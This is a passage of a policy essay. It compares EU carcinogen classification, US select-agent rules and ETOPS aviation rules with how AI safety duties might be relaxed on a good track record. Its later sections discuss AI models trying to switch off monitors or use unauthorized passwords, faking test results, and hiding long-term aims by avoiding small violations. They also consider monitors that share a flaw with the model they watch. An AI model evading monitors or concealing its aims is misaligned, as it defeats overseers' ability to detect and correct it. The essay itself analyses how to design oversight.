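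The court's other reason concerned the meaning of hazard. CLP allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The regulation does not define the term, so the court read it literally, as a property that a substance has "in and of itself". It held that titanium dioxide did not qualify, because the danger came only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs, and was not specific to titanium dioxide among inhaled particles. The committee itself had said the hazard was not intrinsic "in the classical sense".

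France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, read "intrinsic" more broadly, to include hazards arising from a substance's form, physical state or use. This reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Asbestos is dangerous largely because of the shape of its fibres, and it would be odd for a hazard-based system to ignore that. But the General Court also had a point, because if almost any fine dust would have the same effect, a warning about titanium dioxide specifically may mislead people about where the danger lies.

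The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025, on narrower grounds. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. But the annulment still stood because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. That error was enough to annul the classification, so the court did not examine the argument about intrinsic properties.

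So the EU's highest court has neither endorsed nor rejected the General Court's reading of "intrinsic". The consultancy CIRS reports in *ECHA Officially Removes Titanium Dioxide's Carcinogen Classification* that the agency removed the entry from its inventory that September. The judges had found a flaw in the reasoning behind the classification, but nobody had shown that the powder was harmless, and a new proposal could raise the same scientific question.

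The issue may arise again with other minerals. In July 2025, the committee recommended category 1B for talc, an ingredient in many cosmetics and medicines, as ChemRadar reported in *ECHA Publishes CLH Opinion on Talc Classification and Labeling* (2025).

### Is hazard the right basis for a ban?

Critics of the European system object that it treats very unequal dangers alike. Doe and colleagues cite EU guidance that the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion between carcinogens. Two substances at opposite ends of that range can share a category and face the same ban. They argue that a yes-or-no scheme makes scientific sense only if no exposure is safe or all the substances are about equally dangerous. Regulators had reason to assume something like this when they knew little about how chemicals cause cancer, but for many substances they now know more.

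The EU already uses a finer scale to set concentration limits for carcinogens in mixtures. The scale is based on T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to 25% of test animals, after allowing for tumours they would have had anyway. A carcinogen has high potency if its T25 is below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, medium potency between 1 and 100, and low potency above 100. Assessors can then adjust the result for other evidence, such as whether the substance damages DNA. Doe and colleagues propose using this scale for the classification itself. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the proposal relies on the EU's own methods.

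Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher, argued in 2011 that governments were inconsistent. They banned chemicals on the basis of hazard when those chemicals did not matter to their economies, but used risk to justify keeping the ones that did. More recently, scientists at BfR, the German risk institute, warned that a further shift towards hazard would make the system "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent".

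Critics also worry that bans push manufacturers towards worse substitutes. A substitute may be unclassified just because few people have studied it, and a rule based only on classifications will favour it over a substance with a known, manageable hazard.

Defenders reply that regulators rarely know the exposure well enough to calculate the risk. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation*, published by the environmental group ChemSec in June 2026, argues that a chemical can reach factory workers, then consumers, then waste and recycling plants, and that authorities don't know all the places where hazardous chemicals are used. People also take in many chemicals at once, while risk assessments tend to consider them separately. ChemSec prefers the EU's "generic risk approach", which restricts the most harmful substances in widely used products on the assumption that people will come into contact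 with them.

ChemSec's main example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, including baby bottles. Scientists found the first signs of toxicity in the 1930s and evidence of harm to the foetus at low doses in the 1990s. In 2006, the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut that limit by a factor of ten in 2015, then by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when it concluded that people of all ages were at risk from their current exposure. ChemSec argues that the early evidence and the chemical's wide use should have been enough for a ban decades earlier.

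The example shows that an official safe limit can be badly wrong for years while people go on using a product. It is weaker evidence that regulators should generally act on early warnings. ChemSec also lists leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT, but people remember these cases because the substances turned out to be harmful. A fair count would include chemicals that looked equally suspicious at first but turned out to be safe enough, as well as useful products that bans kept off the market, and those losses are hard to see. ChemSec's claim that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical is therefore difficult to test.

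The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Potency is as much a property of a chemical as its ability to cause cancer, so a rule with potency bands would still be hazard-based. Doe and colleagues accept this and say the real dispute is between crude and detailed accounts of hazard. ChemSec allows that specific risk assessments might be useful in a sealed-off environment where all the routes of exposure are known. The two sides still disagree about how often regulators can trust an exposure estimate outside such environments, and who should bear the consequences when the estimate is wrong.

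### The 2026 reform

In July 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify several chemicals laws, including CLP and the rules on cosmetics. The proposal would have exempted substances from the cosmetics ban if their classification was based on the effects of swallowing or inhaling them. A manufacturer could then have argued that a substance dangerous to inhale was acceptable in a skin cream. The National Law Review reported in *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) that governments and members of the European Parliament were reluctant to make it easier to use carcinogens in cosmetics. They dropped the exemption from the deal they reached in June 2026.

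The deal does give companies more time. The European Parliament's *Chemicals*, a press release on the agreement, sets out how long they have once a substance is banned from cosmetics:

| Situation | Stop supplying new products | Clear products from the market |
|---|---|---|
| No company asks for an exemption | 6 months | 12 months |
| Exemption refused because the use is unsafe | 3 months | 9 months |
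| Exemption refused because an alternative exists | 24 months | 36 months |

Hazard therefore still triggers the ban, but risk now influences how soon the ban takes effect. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, describes the periods in its overview, *Chemicals*, as proportionate to the underlying risks.

Parliament approved the law on 22 October by 477 votes to 59, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). The Council followed in November, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that publication is due before the end of the year. The law also postpones a 2024 revision of CLP from the start of 2028 to the start of 2030, and gives suppliers 15 months to change their labels when a substance's classification becomes more severe. These changes reduce the burden on every company the system covers,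 but none of them lets a company escape a classification on the grounds that its product has caused no known harm.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

A capability threshold for AI models works much like a hazard class, and the resulting classification can be undone in a similar way. A retest showing that a model lacks the dangerous ability corresponds to new data showing that a chemical lacks the dangerous property. Running a model with few permissions and no outside connections is like using a pesticide in a closed system. These restrictions may justify that use, but they don't change the model's classification.

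CLP also has a category for doubtful cases, which AI frameworks mostly lack. When the evidence against a chemical is suggestive but not convincing, the chemical goes into category 2, which carries lighter duties. Anthropic had no such category when it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's research threshold. Google's tracked level, which applies in cases of doubt, is closer to category 2.

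The parallel is less exact for propensity, which comes from the same weights as a model's abilities and so might also count as intrinsic. If a regulator counted propensity as well as capability, a developer could apply to have a well-behaved model reclassified, but if it counted only capability, good behaviour could no more remove a classification than a factory's accident record can.

Much would then depend on what "intrinsic" means. A model's tendencies can shift with its system prompt, much as the danger of titanium dioxide depends on the size and quantity of the particles. On the General Court's reading, a tendency to sabotage that appeared only under unusual prompts might not be a property of the model "in and of itself", in which case the model would escape classification. That would be a bad rule for AI, because users and attackers can write unusual prompts. Ćapeta's broader reading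 would cover such a model, but developers would find it harder to prove good behaviour, because they would have to show that the tendency was absent in every form in which people might run the model.

A developer would also face CLP's standards of evidence, which require more evidence to lower concern than to raise it. One way to discount tumours in animals is to give strong evidence that they form by a mechanism that is not relevant to humans. The equivalent for an AI model would be an explanation of why it behaves well that also holds outside the tests. A long list of passed tests would not be enough. Even with a complete explanation, the duties that guard against misuse would still apply.

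## What can lift the US select-agent rules?

The United States regulates dangerous germs and toxins much as the EU regulates carcinogens. Officials list an organism because of the harm it could do, and any laboratory that wants to keep it must take on certain duties, however good its safety record. These duties are lifted mainly when the government takes the organism off the list, the laboratory holds very little of a toxin, or somebody shows that a particular strain or sample is not a serious threat. An Army laboratory relied for more than a decade on evidence that its anthrax samples were dead, but in 2015 a customer found that some of them were alive.

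### How an organism gets onto the list

Congress passed the first version of the rules in 1996, after a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences. Congress strengthened them after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), the programme covers 63 select agents and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and had 230 registered organisations in 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, while the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) covers animals and plants under parallel rules.

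Before listing an agent or toxin that threatens people, the health secretary must consider how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary can add other criteria, such as the needs of children. When CDC applied the law, it looked at factors including an agent's fatality rate, its stability in air, how easy it is to produce, and how heavily an outbreak would burden the health system, according to *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a rule in the Federal Register.

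Unlike the European test for carcinogens, this test takes treatments into account. A new vaccine can be a reason to take a germ off the list, even though the germ itself has not changed. Hazard under the US rules therefore depends partly on how well people can defend themselves. An AI threshold built this way could rise as defences improved, for example if companies learned to fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

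### What a laboratory takes on

*Select Agents and Toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must appoint an official responsible for compliance. It must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, test them in yearly drills, keep detailed records, and report any theft, loss or release.

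Since 2012, the programme has also had a stricter class, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Smallpox has further requirements of its own.

| Agent | Checks on people | Physical security |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed agent | FBI security risk assessment and federal approval, valid for up to three years | Locked storage, away from public areas |
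| Tier 1 | Also the employer's own assessment before access, then continuing monitoring | Also three barriers, intrusion detection, and guards or police within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until they arrive |
| Smallpox | Also Top Secret clearance for unescorted access | Also a fourth barrier and guards on site at all times |

These duties apply to any laboratory registered to hold the agent, even when it has none. A laboratory can ask to end its registration once it no longer has any listed agents, but a record of being careful does not release it from the duties.

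If a laboratory has a bad record, the Federal Select Agent Program can require corrections, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer the case for fines or criminal investigation. The regulations contain no matching reward for a good record. CDC may inspect any registered site without notice, and the regulations do not provide for fewer visits to laboratories that have passed previous inspections. Each laboratory must also inspect its own registered rooms every year.

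The regulations do not fix how often federal inspectors visit, however, so the agencies could visit well-run laboratories less often. In one cost estimate, CDC assumed an average of one inspection every two years. A laboratory inspected less often would still have to maintain its barriers, staff checks and records.

A few uses are exempt from the start. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample does not need to register if it secures the sample, reports it, and destroys or properly transfers it, usually within seven days. Approved medicines that contain a listed toxin generally fall under drug law instead. In a public health emergency, the health secretary can exempt a laboratory for 30 days and extend the exemption once. None of these exemptions depends on how long the laboratory has gone without an accident.

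### Taking an agent off the list

The law requires a review of the list at least every two years, but changing it can take much longer. CDC first asked for comments on the latest changes in March 2020, and they took effect in January 2025. The changes removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect animals but can make people ill. CDC's reasons were that the disease kills few people, rarely spreads between them, and responds to treatment. The Department of Agriculture also removed an animal virus and a plant pathogen, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

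Of the 236 organisations registered in July 2024, 112 had at least one of the three *Brucella* species on their registration. The change relieved all of them of their *Brucella* duties, however careful they had been. But 109 of the 112 were also registered for other listed agents, so only three could leave the programme. APHIS noted that the recommended biosafety levels for handling the bacteria had not changed.

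The same review moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed this, mostly because they thought CDC had not justified treating Nipah differently from similar viruses. CDC pointed to the virus's spread between people, severe long-term effects and estimated fatality rate of 40% to 100%.

When the evidence was unclear, CDC did not change the list. It refused to remove monkeypox virus without more data and to add four hantaviruses because it was unsure that they posed a severe threat. An agent's current status therefore matters a great deal, which is a reason to set the initial AI threshold carefully.

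Easing the rules for one agent can also make them harder to follow and enforce. CDC concluded that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin did not meet the standard for Tier 1, although the toxin did. It kept both in Tier 1 because laboratories had warned that they would struggle to work out which rules applied at each step of an experiment, and CDC expected trouble checking their compliance. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if one version of a model qualified for lighter rules and a closely related version, running on the same systems, did not.

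### Small amounts and weakened strains

Researchers do not have to register to hold small quantities of some toxins. The limit for each lead researcher is, for example, 1 milligram for botulinum toxin and 1,000 milligrams for ricin. Anyone who transfers such an amount must still document who the recipient is and why they need it, and report suspicious activity.

CDC can change these limits without any change in the toxin. In the latest review, it raised the limit for conotoxins from 100 to 200 milligrams. It did so after comparing their lethal doses with those of toxins that had much higher limits and looking at government models of possible attacks.

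The rules have no equivalent allowance for living bacteria and viruses, presumably because a tiny sample can multiply. AI models are more like bacteria, because someone who steals one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they can store. A rule that exempted small numbers of copies would therefore offer little protection.

Some strains of a listed organism are much less dangerous than others. A laboratory can ask the Federal Select Agent Program to exclude a weakened strain, or a toxin modified to be less potent, by submitting scientific evidence that it does not pose a severe threat. The laboratory cannot make that decision itself. The programme's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* explains that officials also consult experts and review published studies.

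At least one strain has been excluded from the rules because of its history of safe use. Candid No. 1 is a weakened strain of the virus that causes Argentine haemorrhagic fever, and Argentina used it to vaccinate farm workers at risk of the disease. A Federal Register notice cites its safe use as a vaccine as the basis for the exclusion.

This is the closest the select-agent rules come to rewarding a track record, though the record belongs to the strain rather than to a laboratory. The record is also unusually informative because vaccination deliberately exposes people to the virus, so a strain that often caused severe disease would have had many chances to do so. A laboratory's accident-free record may show only that its containment works, and a clean record from a closely monitored AI model has the same weakness.

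If someone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the resulting strain falls under the rules again. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* states that the same applies to a weakened toxin if someone restores its toxic activity. The duties return without a new decision by the programme.

If a developer won lighter duties because its AI model behaved well, those duties would need a similar condition, since further training can change a model's tendencies. The biological condition applies only if the manipulation makes the strain dangerous again, so somebody has to notice that it has. The same wording would leave a gap for AI, because a developer might retrain a model to write better code and fail to notice that it had also become more willing to deceive people. It would be safer to reinstate the full duties after any substantial modification, then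 lighten them again if the modified model passed the tests.

A laboratory that restores a strain's virulence takes on the duties in the select-agent rules. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can modify them, and a regulator may never learn who did. A similar condition for AI would therefore work best for models that stay under their developer's control.

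### The anthrax that was supposed to be dead

The rules also exclude organisms that are no longer viable, since dead bacteria cannot infect anyone. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent the material to other laboratories. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) states that a private company told CDC on 22 May 2015 that it had found a low concentration of live spores in one of these shipments.

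GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Officials said in January 2016 that neither laboratory technicians nor the public had been at risk, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *DOD To Change Anthrax Testing, Inactivation*. Even if the officials were right, the recipients had been handling live anthrax that they believed was dead.

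Dugway tested its irradiated spores for survivors, but the tests did not reliably detect them. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* describes a Pentagon review that called the failure to detect live spores the crucial misstep. According to an account published by U.S. Forces Korea, investigators had tested 33 supposedly inactivated batches from Dugway's stock and found live anthrax in 17.

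The review found no single root cause. Inside Defense reported that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but that the protocols were deficient in radiation dosing, testing for surviving organisms and preventing contamination. An inspector who checked only whether staff followed the protocols could have found nothing wrong.

The Army's own investigation was more critical of the laboratory's leadership. It faulted a former commander for perpetuating a "complacent atmosphere" and playing down the severity of earlier incidents, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

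The select-agent programme reports that since 2003 it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories. That period includes every year of the Dugway shipments. The harm record was good, but it did not reveal that a safeguard had been failing for over a decade. The failure was discovered because a recipient tested the material.

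An AI developer could make the same mistake by correctly running every required alignment test when the tests cannot detect the kind of misalignment that matters. More passes on the same tests would not reveal this flaw. The developer would need to run the tests on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave in hidden ways and see how many the tests detected. OpenAI's framework already describes something similar for monitoring, where testers build or imitate a hostile agent.

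CDC tightened the exclusion with *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (January 2017), which added "enhanced biosafety requirements". A laboratory that wants to keep its killed material excluded from the rules must now have data showing that its killing method works, including a test that no live organisms remain. If some strains are known to be more resistant, the laboratory must show that the method works on those strains.

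The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a signed certificate to accompany the material. The laboratory must review its method every year and after any failure. It must also investigate each failure and report it to the authorities if it can't find the cause or if the material has already gone elsewhere. CDC kept the exclusion, but laboratories must keep checking the evidence that supports it. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer relax some safeguards on condition that it keeps checking the tests that justified relaxing them.

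### What the rules cost research

In 2010, Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues published an analysis of anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Casman's figures, which Bob Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, suggest that research became much less efficient. Anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. She estimated that the cost of research rose by a factor of perhaps five for anthrax and two for Ebola.

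The team counted papers, authors and collaborations in publication records. Ebola and anthrax research both grew after 2002 and involved more organisations. Authors also entered and left these fields faster than before, which the team did not see in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, the comparison bacterium. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but fell in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria.

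The study is stronger evidence that research became more expensive than that the rules caused the increase. Funding rose sharply in the same period, and a sudden rise in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar whatever the rules are, because some of the money goes to new buildings and some to drugs or vaccines that may never lead to many papers. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their usefulness.

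Interviews support the idea that the rules caused some of the loss. Researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that getting clearance for a top-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could start training one security level lower. Some of that delay came from the Army's own requirements, which go beyond the federal rules.

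CDC's estimate of the cost of registering is lower, at about $29,000. It assumes that a safety officer spends 12 hours a week on the application for eight months, and it leaves out the cost of building and guarding a secure laboratory. Indirect losses, such as scientists leaving the field or missed discoveries, are even harder to estimate. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) found little, if any, quantitative data on them.

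Those losses could include safety. *Pathogen Security* recounts an argument by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hold back work on defences against the diseases they cover, leaving society more vulnerable. Regulators had a similar concern about *Brucella*. CDC thought that keeping the bacteria on the list would do little for security while slowing research on countermeasures, and APHIS expected their removal to speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Duties on highly capable AI models could have the same drawback if they slowed researchers who use those models to study AI safety.

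## How did twin-engine airliners earn longer routes away from airports?

A laboratory keeps all its select-agent duties even if it never has an accident, but airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft earned looser rules through a good service record. American rules once kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before it lost the other. From 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines go further, first to 120 minutes and then to 180, as the record showed how rarely engines failed. The system is known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

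ETOPS, the rules on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport, is the clearest case of a safety restriction that regulators relaxed as experience accumulated. This worked because engine failures happen often enough for regulators to measure their rate, and because the way they lead to a crash is well understood. AI developers have not yet shown that any minor misbehaviour by their models predicts catastrophe in the same way.

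### The 60-minute limit

The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the circular that launched ETOPS, traces the limit on flying away from airports to a 1936 rule. Airlines then had to show that usable landing fields lay at least every 100 miles along a route. The later version allowed planes to fly up to an hour from an airport, measured at the speed they can maintain on one engine, and applied over both land and sea.

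Regulators developed the limit in the era of piston engines. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), they judged the risk of long flights by the number of engines, based on engine reliability at the time. The limit worked much like a hazard-based rule because it covered every twin by default, however reliable its engines were.

Jet engines were far more reliable, and by the 1980s some new twins could fly as far as older aircraft with three or four engines. The FAA could already grant exceptions, and in 1977 it had allowed twins in the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. Airlines now wanted to fly twins from the United States to Europe.

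### From 60 minutes to 180

Under the 1985 circular, a route that went up to 120 minutes from an airport needed two approvals. One covered the aircraft type with a particular engine. The other covered the airline, because even a well-designed engine can fail if a mechanic leaves an oil line loose.

For the first approval, the FAA normally wanted the worldwide fleet to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. An engine-hour is one engine running for one hour, so a twin adds two for each hour it flies. FAA specialists then studied every significant failure and checked that the manufacturer had corrected its cause. They also had to find that the chance of both engines failing independently was no more than 1 in 100 million per hour.

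The FAA set no maximum rate for single engine shutdowns until late 1988, when a revised circular introduced one and made it possible to fly routes up to 180 minutes from an airport. The 2007 rule added a stricter rate for most flights beyond 180 minutes.

| Maximum distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes expected to bring it down to 0.02 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
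| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute flights with them |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | At least an existing 180-minute approval |

The aircraft type itself usually needed a year of 120-minute service before it could move up to 180-minute service. The FAA could shorten these periods if it had other good evidence, such as experience with the same engine on a different aircraft.

Twin-engine airliners could earn longer routes despite some engine shutdowns. A fleet at the shutdown-rate limit for 120-minute routes would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, and a fleet at the limit for 180-minute routes would have five. The FAA wanted to know why each one had happened and whether it could happen again. A developer that reports no serious misbehaviour by its AI model offers a different kind of evidence, because it has no failures to explain and so learns less about what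 might cause one.

Airlines also took on new duties in return for longer routes. Their aircraft needed at least three independent generators, and cargo-hold fire suppression had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. Crews needed extra training, and mechanics had to follow a more demanding maintenance programme. The service record was only part of the case for longer routes, because the FAA was replacing a crude limit with more specific protections.

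ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA partly credits ETOPS for the drop, because manufacturers and airlines had to keep fixing problems to stay below the limit.

### The chance of losing both engines

Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, includes a formula for turning a shutdown rate into the chance of losing both engines:

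$$p = \frac{2 \times C(T-t) \times Mt}{T}$$

Here *p* is the chance per hour of flight, *T* is the length of the flight in hours, and *t* is the length of the diversion. *C* is an engine's hourly shutdown rate in cruise, about half its overall rate. *M* is the shutdown rate of the remaining engine, which has to work harder, and is about twice the overall rate. The factor of 2 is there because either engine could fail first.

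On an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, if the engines just meet the 180-minute standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, *C* is 0.00001 and *M* is 0.00004.

- The chance that one engine stops during the first five hours is 2 × 0.00001 × 5, or 1 in 10,000.
- The chance that the other then stops during the diversion is 0.00004 × 3, or about 1 in 8,300.
- Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 83 million flights, or 1.5 in a billion per hour.

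EASA's limit for diversions of this length is 3 in a billion per hour, so the flight passes. Because the formula multiplies two shutdown rates, halving the overall rate cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, used the same reasoning, under which aircraft could fly routes with four times the average diversion distance at no extra risk if engines failed half as often.

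The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that they have no common cause and the first does not cause the second. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine. For the same flight, the chance of losing both engines that way would be 1 in 10 million, about eight times the chance of two independent failures.

The FAA recognised in 2003 that shared causes, chain reactions and running out of fuel were a bigger threat than unrelated engine failures. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all its engines after mechanics incorrectly installed the same kind of part on each one. One precaution is to bar anyone from working on more than one engine at the same time. Regulators could not have learned how much such precautions mattered from shutdown statistics, which mostly record engines failing one at a time.

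### Testing in place of experience

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service, when it would have no service record at all. In 1994, the FAA agreed to accept five things instead, which the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) lists in a later review:

- a design meant to prevent engine failures
- lessons from problems with earlier aircraft
- extensive testing
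- no significant failures in those tests
- a system for tracking and fixing problems once the aircraft was in service.

Each engine type went through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, then 1,000 real ones on a test aircraft. In EASA's current version of the ground test, engineers unbalance the engine so that it vibrates heavily, and simulate three diversions of the maximum length.

The FAA approved the first version of the 777 on 30 May 1995, shortly before it entered service. None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least a year. Serious design problems then appeared in all three, and their shutdown rates peaked between 0.016 and 0.021. The manufacturers and regulators dealt with the problems quickly enough that airlines could keep flying the routes.

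The FAA found that warning signs of most of the early failures had appeared in the tests. Engineers had noticed wear or damage when they took the test engines apart, but they had recorded it as minor deviations and had not been required to work out how it might get worse. The FAA's revised conditions (2003) therefore added inspections after the tests and required the manufacturer to analyse anything abnormal. AI developers could likewise ask what odd behaviour in pre-release tests might turn into in a more capable model or with wider access.

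Boeing's 737 Next Generation also did well in testing. It had not flown the special 1,000-flight programme, so the FAA agreed to consider it for 120-minute routes after 15,000 engine-hours in service. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. It then had six in three months, and its shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, above the limit of 0.05. The 15,000 hours had been weak evidence, because a fleet right at the limit would average less than one shutdown in that time.

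The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, by which time it had more than 300,000 engine-hours. The review concluded that although failures in testing can show that a design is not ready, a design that has had none may still not be ready. It also found that a fast-growing fleet could produce new problems before engineers had fixed the old ones.

The 2007 rule wrote both routes into law. A manufacturer can rely on service experience, on the design and testing used for the 777, or on a combination. As of September 2026, the FAA still required 250,000 engine-hours for the service-experience route, unless a manufacturer had acceptable evidence to make up for fewer. The design-and-testing route also depends on experience, but after approval. EASA requires manufacturers to keep a special reporting system running for at least the first 100,000 engine-hours, and for longer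 if the shutdown rate is not yet stable.

### What would count as an engine shutdown for an AI model?

An engine shutdown is a precursor, an event that usually does no harm but can lead to one that does. Precursors are useful because they happen much more often than disasters. A fleet of 100 twins, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and could have seven shutdowns a year without exceeding the strictest limit.

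The closest equivalent for an AI model is probably an attempt, caught in time, to get around its restrictions, such as using a password that nobody gave it or trying to switch off a monitor. Developers could count confirmed attempts per 1,000 hours of work. OpenAI has already done something similar by counting flags for misaligned behaviour when it compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model.

People would argue about what to count, as they did with engines. The FAA counts a shutdown if a pilot briefly cycles the start control, but not if the engine restarts itself automatically or keeps running without producing the thrust the pilot wants. Defense Daily pointed out that a crew could idle a troubled engine instead of shutting it down, which would keep the event out of the statistics but might make a worse failure more likely. EASA's reporting system for newly approved engines covers precautionary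 reductions in thrust as well as shutdowns. An AI developer whose duties depended on a low count would have a similar incentive to classify doubtful cases as honest mistakes.

Detection is a harder problem. A pilot will notice when an engine stops, but a model's attempted violation is recorded only if a person or a monitor catches it. Suppose one model makes 100 attempts and its monitor catches half of them. A more capable successor makes 200, but its monitor catches only a tenth. The recorded count falls from 50 to 20 even though the number of attempts has doubled. To interpret a falling count, a developer would need to plant violations regularly and measure what share the monitor catches.

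### From small violations to a disaster

A twin that loses one engine far from land is one more failure away from a crash. Because the path from shutdown to crash is so simple, regulators can calculate the risk from the shutdown rate.

Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI model that fakes a test result. The faking might come from a general willingness to deceive people, which would make it a useful warning of sabotage, or from a bad habit learned in training that has little to do with sabotage. A model with dangerous long-term aims might even avoid small violations because they would attract attention, so a low count wouldn't be reassuring.

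Researchers could train some models to have hidden aims and others not to, then compare how often each group commits small violations under normal monitoring. If the rates were about the same, the number of small violations would be a poor basis for easing restrictions.

A developer might also try to multiply two probabilities, as the regulators do, using the chance that a model attempts sabotage and the chance that the monitor misses it. This again assumes independence, which is doubtful if the monitor is a copy of the same model, because whatever flaw led the model to attempt sabotage might also lead its copy to ignore the sabotage. A separately trained monitor would be safer for the same reason that airlines keep one mechanic from working on both engines.

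### Reporting, and keeping the aircraft the same

Regulators could calculate a shutdown rate because they had both the number of shutdowns and the number of hours flown. The 1985 circular called for details of every shutdown in the world fleet, including the date, airline, engine, symptoms and cause. Regulators could then spot a fault that had appeared only once at each of five airlines. An AI regulator would likewise need usage figures as well as violation reports from every developer and major customer. Without usage figures, it could not tell whether a drop in incidents meant that a model was becoming safer or that people were just using it less.

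The record also has to describe a reasonably stable system. For each approved combination of aircraft and engine, a document lists the required parts, maintenance and procedures. Since 1990, the FAA has added requirements to these lists only through formal safety orders. An equivalent document for an AI model would cover its weights, system prompt, tools, permissions and monitoring. Developers change these often, and each change makes the earlier record less relevant.

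A developer running 10,000 copies of an AI model at once could accumulate 250,000 hours in just over a day. EASA, however, normally wants a new engine to have 12 months in service as well as 100,000 engine-hours, and looks for experience across the conditions the engine is likely to meet. A day of routine coding by thousands of copies would provide little evidence of how a model behaves in a crisis or with access to something valuable. But if regulators required 12 months for each step, a developer might replace the model before it qualified.

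If a modified engine is similar enough to an approved one, EASA usually reduces the experience it requires, normally to 50,000 engine-hours. That reduction is reasonable when engineers can identify what has changed, although the 737 MAX later showed how badly reliance on similarity can go wrong.

A safety record can also become outdated when operating conditions change. In 2007, the FAA extended some ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. Some airlines and manufacturers objected that 35 years of safe flying had shown the requirements were unnecessary. The FAA replied that aircraft were now flying over more remote regions, including the Arctic, while some of the airports they might need in an emergency had closed. Similarly, an AI model that has behaved well as a coding assistant would be in a new situation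 if its developer put it in charge of security.

### Continued monitoring and withdrawal

After approving an aircraft, the FAA tracks its engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. In Europe, EASA reduces its surveillance over time. Once a family of engines has run for 500,000 hours in a wide range of conditions, and every approved model has met its target for two years, EASA can declare the family mature. The manufacturer must keep monitoring reliability, but if nothing goes wrong, it sends EASA only basic statistics once a year.

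Engine shutdowns are just as easy to count when an aircraft is allowed to fly further from an airport. But a developer that relaxes its monitoring because a model has behaved well loses much of the evidence of whether the good behaviour is continuing. It would make more sense to ease other requirements first, such as limits on which tasks the model can do, and leave the monitoring in place.

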